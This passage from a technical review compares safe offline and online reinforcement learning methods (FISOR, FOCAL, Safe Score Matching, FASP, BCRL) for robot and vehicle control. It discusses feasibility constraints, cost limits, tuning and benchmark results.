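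*CS-Pi* (2026) makes the same objection to redrawing actions until one is safe, which wastes almost all draws when safe actions are rare. It instead moves a draw to the nearest safe action, adds noise and samples again from there. This requires computing the nearest safe action, which a learned Q_h doesn't directly provide.

FOCAL also varies how widely it draws its codes. The spread is 1 in states far from any violation and shrinks to 0.1 near the border and beyond it. On DroneRun, this varying spread gave a cost of 0.58, compared with 0.80 for a fixed spread of 1 and 1.33 for a fixed spread of 0.1, so narrow draws are not safer in themselves. On CarGoal1, the varying spread met the limit and all three fixed spreads exceeded it. FOCAL's record on the 26 tasks therefore depends partly on varying the spread.

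Errors in Q_h directly affect which actions the rule chooses. Keswani and colleagues checked the executed actions on three tasks where violations occurred. Q_h had approved the action in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation in the same episode. These figures may overstate the errors in Q_h, because the approved action may have been safe and the policy may have made its mistake later. The opposite error, rejecting a safe action, is more informative. Q_h had rejected the executed action in 22% to 32% of the steps with no later violation. The rule executes a rejected action only when Q_h rejects every candidate, so the robot was ignoring reward in those steps.

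Selection doesn't correct misleading reward values either. Like FISOR, FOCAL learns its reward values without regard to safety, so it would also take the worse branch at the fork described earlier.

Selection helps more on some tasks than on others. On Hopper, going from one candidate to 16 raised the return from 0.50 to 0.83 and cut the cost from 0.40 to zero. On Walker2d, 64 candidates cut the cost from 0.50 to 0.31 but slightly lowered the return. FOCAL met the cost limit on all five tasks in this test even with a single candidate, so its training was enough to meet the limit without selection.

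Generating many candidates also takes computing time. *EpiFlow* avoids this by training a policy that produces one action in one pass. If no target return is compatible with safety, the policy acts to recover.

### Safe Score Matching

The methods so far in this section learn from fixed data. Li and colleagues apply the split to diffusion policies trained online. An online learner has no good recorded actions to imitate at first, and computing gradients through every noise-removal step is slow and unreliable. Their method, Safe Score Matching (SSM), builds on Q-score matching, which trains the network to move a noisy action in the direction that increases Q_r.

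SSM starts from the distribution of actions that the policy should have:

- in a feasible state, proportional to exp(α_r·Q_r) if Q_h ≤ 0, and zero otherwise
- in an infeasible state, proportional to exp(−β·Q_h)

This distribution is close to FISOR's target without the behavior policy. The network learns the slope of the distribution's logarithm, which is α_r times the slope of Q_r in a feasible state and −β times the slope of Q_h in an infeasible one. Taking the logarithm removes the exponential, so errors in Q_r and Q_h affect what the network learns through their slopes, as in FOCAL.

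An unsafe action in a feasible state has zero probability, so its log-probability has no slope. In Li and colleagues' control tasks, SSM instead moves the action in the direction that lowers Q_h, a signal that FOCAL discards.

SSM usually decides whether a state is feasible by taking the lowest Q_h among eight actions, one from the policy and seven random variations of it. For a given Q_h, this can only overestimate the minimum over all actions, so it errs toward caution. If Q_h is never off by more than ε, an estimate of −ε or lower guarantees that the state is feasible, because the action with that estimate has a true value of at most zero. Li and colleagues keep the threshold at zero and acknowledge that it is hard to know when such an error bound holds.

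#### Experiments

The control tasks were a drone following a circle within a height band, a drone flying to a target in three dimensions, and a simulated F-16 that had to hold a low altitude. SSM tracked the circle with the smallest error, ended closest to the target and stabilized the F-16 most often. Its predictions of which starting states were safe were also the most precise in the target and F-16 tasks. In the circle task, SSM classified the fewest states as safe, and RESPO's predictions were more precise.

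Li and colleagues also tested SSM on two robots with a speed limit. The cost in the table is the number of steps above the limit in a 1,000-step episode, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Swimmer return | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| RCRL | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| ALGD (diffusion policy, expected cost) | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
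| CAL (Lagrangian, expected cost) | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |

SSM had by far the lowest costs. RCRL's average on HalfCheetah combines very different runs. In two of the five, its multiplier fell to about zero and the robot broke the speed limit at almost every step. This adds to the evidence that RCRL's joint training can be unstable, although Li and colleagues were testing their own version of a competing method and trained it for less time than its reference settings assume.

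For these two robots, Li and colleagues replaced the slope-based training target with an estimate computed from weighted samples. The results in the table therefore support SSM's two-part distribution but don't show whether the slope-following version works.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of SSM's benefit comes from its type of policy. On CarGoal1, they trained a diffusion policy and a bell-curve policy with the same Lagrangian method and an expected-cost limit of zero. The diffusion policy earned a reward of 36.3 at a cost of 1.27, and the bell-curve policy earned 29.0 at a cost of 5.67. SSM earned 36.1 at a cost of 1.00, so splitting the objective changed little on this task when the policy was a diffusion model.

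The number of actions used to judge feasibility affected the balance between safety and performance. In the three-dimensional drone task, eight actions gave the smallest final error, 0.32, with violations in 2.2% of episodes. With 32 actions, there were no violations, but the error was 0.45. Other settings followed no consistent pattern, so a user would have to test them. SSM doesn't prevent violations during training. In the speed-limit tasks, its cost peaked within the first 100,000 steps and then stayed low.

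### Labels from recorded trajectories

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, by Tao, Xiong and colleagues, labels actions as safe or unsafe directly from what happened after them in the data. If the robot violated the constraint k steps after an action, that action gets a score of 0.95ᵏ. An action counts as unsafe if its score is above 0.5, meaning that a violation followed within about 14 steps.

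These labels are easy to compute, but they show what the recorded robot did rather than what the safest policy could have done. If a driver brakes at half force from 30 meters and crashes, the actions shortly before the crash are labeled unsafe, including any taken while full braking could still have prevented it. The labels also miss a violation that is already unavoidable but still 50 steps away. In a deterministic system, a recorded safe stretch does prove that safety was possible for that long.

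The method, FASP, then trains a classifier on the labels and generates extra actions, some that the classifier marks as unsafe and some unlike anything in the data. Training raises the cost values of these actions and lowers their reward values. Tao and colleagues derive how low the reward values must be for safe actions to rank higher. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a violation within 14 steps, the threshold is 1 − 1/0.99¹⁴, or about −0.15.

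The proof treats this threshold as a reward received at every later step, but training applies it to the average value of the generated actions. The difference matters when rewards are negative. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the threshold is about −1.15. A safe action that earns −1 at every step has a value of −100, so it would still rank below an unsafe one.

FASP uses feasibility to shape the values, but its policy has no separate goal for infeasible states. The policy maximizes reward under a limit on expected cost, with a single multiplier.

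On nine DSRL tasks, FASP met the cost limit every time, with an average return of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08. FISOR had an average return of 0.48 and an average cost of 0.25. FASP's return was higher on all nine tasks, but FISOR's higher average cost comes entirely from AntRun, where its cost was 2.31. On the other eight tasks, FISOR's cost averaged about 0.01, which was lower than FASP's. Keswani and colleagues list a cost of 0.03 for FISOR on AntRun, so the 2.31 may reflect a different setup or an unlucky run.

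The threshold for unsafe labels had a large effect. Each cell shows return and cost.

| Threshold | Steps ahead | AntVelocity | CarCircle | PointGoal2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.21 / 2.66 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0.89 / 1.22 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 14 | 0.83 / 0.07 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 24 | 0.41 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 32 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 |

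Looking only one step ahead led to violations on all three tasks, while looking 24 or more steps ahead greatly reduced the return on two of them. A threshold of 0.75 gave the highest return within the limit on CarCircle but exceeded the limit on the other two tasks.

### When each choice is preferable

With a fixed dataset, FISOR's weights are the better choice if the recorded actions include good ones and the robot has time to run a diffusion model. The weights favor recorded actions, and on the driving tasks they gave the same return as FOCAL with fewer violations. Following slopes makes more sense if the robot must act quickly, or if the recorded actions are mediocre and a small change would improve them. It also requires data dense enough for the slopes between recorded actions to be reliable.

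Selection at run time is easy to add to a trained policy. It is most useful when the policy already proposes safe actions fairly often, and a few hundred test episodes can show whether it does. When a good simulator is available, SSM is the more natural option, because the learner can try actions missing from a dataset and crashes do no harm.

FASP's labels suit tasks in which a violation soon follows the mistake that caused it, provided the user accepts a limit on average cost. They would work poorly for the delivery robot with too little charge, because it makes its mistake a thousand steps before it stops on the crossing.

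## Whether the design removes the tuning of a cost limit

FISOR, FOCAL and RCRL all train without a cost limit. Zheng and colleagues present this as a practical advantage, because anyone who uses an expected-cost method has to find a workable limit for each new task. This involves both choosing a limit, by deciding how much violation is acceptable, and tuning it, by trying different values until the trained policy behaves acceptably. The value that works may not be the amount of violation the user had in mind.

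### The case against cost limits

A cost limit has no natural value. If every violating step costs 1 and the limit is 10 per episode, doubling the episode length halves the allowed rate of violations. If costs are discounted at γ = 0.99, a limit of 5 rules out ten violations in a row at the start of an episode but permits the same ten a hundred steps later. The hard constraint h ≤ 0 does not change with episode length or the timing of violations.

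The best limit also differs from task to task. Yu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both say that finding it takes engineering intuition. A delivery robot may stay well below a limit of 10 in an empty corridor but be unable to stay within it in a crowded one. Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve the problem, because in the test by Ganai and colleagues it left a Lagrangian method with almost no return.

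The most serious complaint about cost limits is that a lower limit doesn't reliably produce a safer policy. Zheng and colleagues trained several expected-cost methods with three different limits in each of three environments. Most of the methods were very sensitive to the limit, and in some cases a small limit led to a higher final cost. FISOR, which takes no limit, did better than the others with its usual settings.

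They don't trace the cause of the reversals, but errors in the learned cost values could explain them. Suppose every recorded action in some state leads to a total cost of about 12. Another action, absent from the dataset, would lead to a cost of 30, but the network predicts 3. The policy can keep to the recorded actions when the limit is 15, but when it is 5, only the unrecorded action appears to meet the limit, so the policy takes it and the cost rises to 30.

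The test gives good reason for caution about these methods, but it covers only three environments. Some sensitivity to the limit is intended, since a limit that never changed the policy would be useless. The sensitivity is a fault when the cost exceeds the limit, or rises when the limit is lowered. A matching test would have varied FISOR's own settings in the same three environments.

### What the user still has to set

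FISOR uses the same settings on all 26 benchmark tasks, which range from a swimming robot with a speed limit to a car in dense traffic. This is good evidence that it needs little tuning per task, although the list of settings is fairly long. The last two rows of the table are for RCRL, which trains online.

| Setting | Value in FISOR | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Violation function h and its scale M | −1 if safe, 25 if not | the border |
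| Discount γ | 0.99 | the border |
| Expectile τ | 0.9 | the border: a lower value shrinks the feasible set |
| Weight on reward, α₁ | 3 | caution: how strongly the policy favors reward among permitted actions |
| Weight on safety, α₂ | 5 | caution in infeasible states |
| Number of candidate actions | 16 | caution: more candidates make the policy safer and slower to earn reward |
| Caps on the weights | 100 and 150 | mostly stability |
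| Learning rate and batch sizes | 0.0003; 256 and 2,048 | stability |
| Multiplier cap λ_max (RCRL) | – | caution, and stability if it is very high |
| Order of the learning rates (RCRL) | – | stability, and indirectly the border |

The learning rates in RCRL affect the border because a multiplier that learns too fast can make the policy treat feasible states as infeasible.

The choice of h deserves the most attention because, like a cost limit, it can affect how strict the constraint is. For example, a user who wants a robot to keep away from people has to choose a distance. Setting h = 2 − distance requires the robot to stay at least 2 meters away, and replacing the 2 with a 1 loosens the constraint everywhere. Choosing this number is still a decision about how much risk to accept, although it has a physical meaning that an engineer can defend, which a cost limit of 10 per episode usually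 lacks.

The scale M has no such meaning when h takes only two values. Zheng and colleagues used a single setting, M = 25, across the main benchmark, but M = 1 in their imitation experiments on three driving datasets. By the earlier calculation, the discounted value has the right sign for delays of up to 324 steps with M = 25 but only 68 with M = 1.

Zheng and colleagues concede that FISOR has more settings to tune than other methods, but argue that its results are not sensitive to them. When they varied the expectile and the number of candidates, neither had much effect on whether the policy met the cost limit. That is reassuring, but the sweep covered only one task, CarPush1, and left out M, γ, α₁ and α₂.

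FOCAL, from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keeps M = 25 and needs no weight between reward and safety, but it needs a step size for each. Training divides the step size by the average size of the predicted values, so a user doesn't have to change it just because one task's rewards are a hundred times larger than another's. The minimum spread of FOCAL's random codes is another setting that can affect safety.

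The design reduces tuning for someone who wants as few violations as possible, because there is no limit to search for and the default settings work across many tasks. Someone who wants a particular amount of caution still has to tune other settings. If a company accepts one violation in every ten episodes, for example, neither τ = 0.9 nor 16 candidates corresponds to that rate. An engineer would have to change a setting, run test episodes and change it again, which is the same work that an unreliable cost limit requires.

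### What the benchmark counts as safe

FISOR doesn't use a cost limit in training, but whether it counts as safe in evaluation depends on one. DSRL's standard limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two groups of tasks. Zheng and colleagues chose stricter limits, 10 and 5 respectively, to imitate safety-critical uses. Even under these limits, FISOR counts as safe on CarPush2 while incurring a cost of about 8.9 per episode (0.89 normalized).

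FISOR's published costs also show how many tasks it would pass under other limits.

| Limit on average cost per episode, all tasks | Tasks FISOR would pass, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 0 (to two decimals) | 7 |

FISOR is still far safer than most of the methods in that comparison. But the claim that it is "safe on all 26 tasks" depends on limits of 10 and 5, which someone had to choose, and is not evidence that the policy satisfies a hard constraint.

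An average also doesn't show how violations are spread across episodes. If each violating step has a cost of 1, an average of 8.9 could mean about nine violating steps in every episode, or 89 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. The share of episodes without any violation would test the hard constraint directly, but the main benchmark results don't include it.

### Comparing returns fairly

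The same limits affect the comparison of returns. Other methods can get more reward by incurring costs up to the limit, while staying far below it doesn't count in favor of a method designed for zero violations. The table shows the six tasks on which another method met the limit and had a higher return than FISOR, with costs converted to cost per episode.

| Task | Best other method | Its return | Its cost | FISOR return | FISOR cost |
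|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | CDT | 0.98 | 9.1 | 0.89 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | CDT | 0.97 | 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.0 |
| BallRun | CDT | 0.32 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.0 |
| CarCircle | TREBI | 0.49 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| DroneRun | CDT | 0.58 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| CarRun | COptiDICE | 0.92 | 0.0 | 0.73 | 0.7 |

In the first four tasks, the other method had higher return but more violations, so FISOR's result may well be better for a user who cares about safety. In DroneRun and CarRun, a method with an expected-cost constraint had higher return and lower cost than FISOR. Two tasks out of 26 don't show that these methods are safer overall, but they show that a hard constraint in the objective doesn't guarantee fewer violations from the trained policy.

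A fairer test would compare returns at the same actual cost. An experimenter could train an expected-cost method with many limits and plot each policy's return against the cost it incurs. Varying FISOR's expectile or candidate count would give a second curve. If one curve lies above the other, its method achieves a higher return at every cost, and the comparison does not depend on the benchmark's limit.

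The two methods should also use the same kind of policy network and select among candidate actions in the same way at run time. Otherwise the test would measure more than the effect of the objective, since FISOR's safety also depends heavily on its diffusion model. Because the question is about tuning, each method should get the same number of trial runs to find its settings. A method that needs 50 trials to reach a good result is less useful than one that needs five, even if the final policies are equally good.

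### When some cost is acceptable

All of this assumes that the ideal cost is zero, which is true of collisions but not of fuel, wear or delay. Suppose h is positive whenever a delivery van burns fuel, and the van has to burn some to keep its cargo cold. Every state is then infeasible, so the two-part objective leaves out reward everywhere and only minimizes fuel use, and the van never leaves the depot.

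Brahmanage and Kumar trained policies on about two years of ship movements in the busy Singapore Strait. A ship incurs a cost of 1 whenever it comes within 555 meters of another vessel, which experts regard as a close-quarters situation. In the most congested fifth of the recorded scenarios, human captains were this close to another ship in 30% of time steps. A rule against ever getting so close would make many of these situations infeasible from the start. The design would then optimize only for keeping distance and ignore whether the ship reaches port.

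A limit can also change after training, at least in principle. A ship operator may accept more close encounters on a day with heavy traffic, or a fleet manager may allow less brake wear before a long holiday. FISOR's user can draw more candidate actions at run time to make the policy more cautious, but cannot set a cost limit of 20 one day and 40 the next.

Many expected-cost methods can't change the limit without retraining either, because they train a separate policy for each limit. Doing so requires a policy that takes the limit as an input.

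### Making the remaining budget part of the state

A van that has to burn fuel can still obey a hard constraint: it must never use more than it has. Yu and colleagues point this out in a brief remark. Let η(s) be the budget left in state s and define

h(s) = −η(s)

so that h is positive once the van has overspent. V_h is then the largest overspend on the trajectory, and the rest of the theory applies unchanged. They don't test the idea. It also requires that the state include the remaining budget, because two vans at the same spot may have different amounts of fuel left.

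If costs are never negative, the budget can only shrink, so the largest h comes at the end of the trajectory. In a deterministic system without discounting, this gives

Q_h*(s, a) = cost of a + least possible cost afterwards − η(s)

An action is safe if the budget covers both the action itself and the cheapest way to finish.

#### Three stretches of road

Suppose the van has three stretches of road left and a budget of 4 liters. On each stretch it can drive fast, using 2 liters, or slowly, using 1 liter, except on the middle stretch, where driving slowly uses none because the road runs downhill. Driving fast earns rewards of 4, 7 and 5 on the three stretches, and driving slowly earns 2, 1 and 2. The table shows each step of the best plan.

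| Stretch | Budget left | Action | Fuel used | Least fuel afterwards | Q_h* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | fast | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | **slow** | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | **fast** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | slow | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | fast | 2 | 0 | +1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | **slow** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The van drives slowly, then fast, then slowly, earning a total reward of 11 and using exactly 4 liters of fuel. Driving fast on the first stretch is also safe, but earns at most 10 in total. On the last stretch the van would earn more by driving fast, but only 1 liter is left, so the constraint rules it out.

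The policy can also adjust to unexpected fuel use. If the van uses 2 liters on the first stretch instead of 1 because of a headwind, it reaches the second stretch with 2 liters left. Driving fast there now has Q_h* = +1, so the van drives slowly.

One policy covers every starting budget. With 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 liters, the best total reward is 5, 8, 11, 14 or 16, respectively. With 1 liter, the starting state is infeasible because even the slowest plan uses 2 liters. The two-part objective then excludes reward, so the van drives slowly all the way and exceeds the budget by 1 liter.

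The user still has to choose the budget, but no longer has to tune it if the learned values are accurate. For example, a user who wants to use at most 4 liters sets the budget to 4.

#### Tracking the budget during training

Sauté RL (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the reward to enforce that budget. Brahmanage and Kumar note that it needs online training because it tracks the budget while the agent acts. Zheng and colleagues adapted it to fixed datasets as they did RCRL, and even after careful tuning it met the limit on only three of the 26 tasks. Again, this result is stronger evidence about moving an online method offline than about the method itself.

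Brahmanage and Kumar designed the budget method mentioned earlier, BCRL (budget-conditioned reachability reinforcement learning), for fixed datasets. It first learns Q_C*(s, a), the lowest expected discounted cost after taking action a in state s, without using reward. It permits an action if Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ, where δ is the remaining budget. This is the rule from the van example with discounting added. An ordinary offline learner then maximizes reward, using recorded transitions paired with budgets that permit the recorded action. The method needs no multiplier because the cost values don't depend on reward.

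In a deterministic system, the budget after an action with cost c becomes

δ' = (δ − c) / γ

The division by γ corrects for discounting. Later violations count for less, so the same budget allows more of them. If the agent commits no violations at γ = 0.99, its budget doubles in about 69 steps. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, in this case, a deterministic policy satisfies the overall limit if and only if it takes only permitted actions.

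Randomness breaks this rule. Suppose an action costs nothing, but the cheapest way to continue afterwards costs either 0 or 4, with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, Q_C* is 2, so a budget of 2 permits the action. If the agent is unlucky, it then needs 4 and has only 2, so no action is permitted. BCRL therefore uses a different update for random environments:

δ' = V_C*(s') + (δ − Q_C*(s, a)) / γ

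where V_C*(s') is the lowest expected cost from the next state. The unlucky agent now gets a budget of 4 and the lucky one a budget of 0. Some action is always permitted, and the expected cost stays within the original limit. But half of the runs in this example cost 4, twice the original budget. In a random environment, then, the method enforces an expected-cost constraint after all, and the objection that a policy can be safe on average and still fail badly in some runs applies to it too.

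At run time BCRL uses a different rule, which divides the unspent budget evenly over the remaining steps and converts the result into a discounted budget. With a limit of 20 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the policy starts with an input of about 2.0. If it has spent nothing after 500 steps, the input rises to about 4.0. This is a sensible way to convert a per-episode limit into a policy input, but the proofs don't cover it. The policy also never trains with a budget too small for the recorded action, so it has no examples of what to do after overspending. Only the version for known dynamics has an explicit fallback, which is to take the action with the lowest Q_C*.

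#### Results with budgets

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on 38 DSRL tasks with the benchmark's standard limits. Its average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks, and on 16 of them it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. CAPS, which switches between several policies according to the remaining budget, met the limit on 34. The two methods had similar returns on the robot tasks, but on the driving tasks BCRL's average return was 0.69 and CAPS's was 0.38. Each figure averages the results for three limits, so a policy could exceed one limit and still pass.

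BCRL and FISOR share 26 of these tasks. The table sets their results side by side.

| Tasks | FISOR return | FISOR cost per episode | BCRL return | BCRL cost, share of limit | BCRL limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9) | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 47% | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 67% | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 81% | 10, 20, 40 |

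The results come from two separate studies with different training lengths and networks, so only large differences are informative. On the driving tasks, BCRL earned nearly twice FISOR's return. If it used 81% of each limit, it incurred a cost of 8 to 32 per episode, compared with about 1 for FISOR. Whether the extra return justifies the extra cost depends on what the costs represent, and for collisions it clearly would not. On the six car tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, BCRL had a lower average return than FISOR, 0.10 against 0.16, even though its limits were looser.

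In the Singapore Strait, BCRL reached the destination in 88% of episodes and was in close quarters in 26% of steps, a little less than the captains' 30%. CAPS was in close quarters in 23% of steps but reached the destination in only 73% of episodes. Another method, CCAC, was in close quarters in 11% of steps but never reached the destination.

BCRL also has an expectile, which can matter more than the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar varied the expectile for the cost values on eight tasks. Each cell shows normalized cost, then return.

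| Task | Expectile 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.07 / 0.20 | 3.09 / 0.06 | 3.79 / 0.01 |
| DroneRun | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.00 / −0.01 |
| HopperVelocity | 1.19 / 0.39 | 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.21 / 0.43 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 2.19 / 0.30 | 0.98 / 0.49 | 1.19 / 0.57 |

On BallRun, raising the expectile from 0.2 to 0.3 took the policy's cost from almost zero to three times the limit. On DroneRun, the same change made the policy safer but eliminated most of its return. On six of the eight tasks, cost fell steadily as the expectile rose, contrary to Brahmanage and Kumar's description of a lower expectile as more conservative. This is likely because a low expectile underestimates future costs, so the budget seems to allow more than it does.

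They used a different expectile for each of the three groups of tasks and found their settings by hand, with the help of an automated search. A user with only a fixed dataset may have no simulator in which to repeat that search. Without one, the user can still set a budget of 20 but can't check before deployment whether the policy will stay within it.
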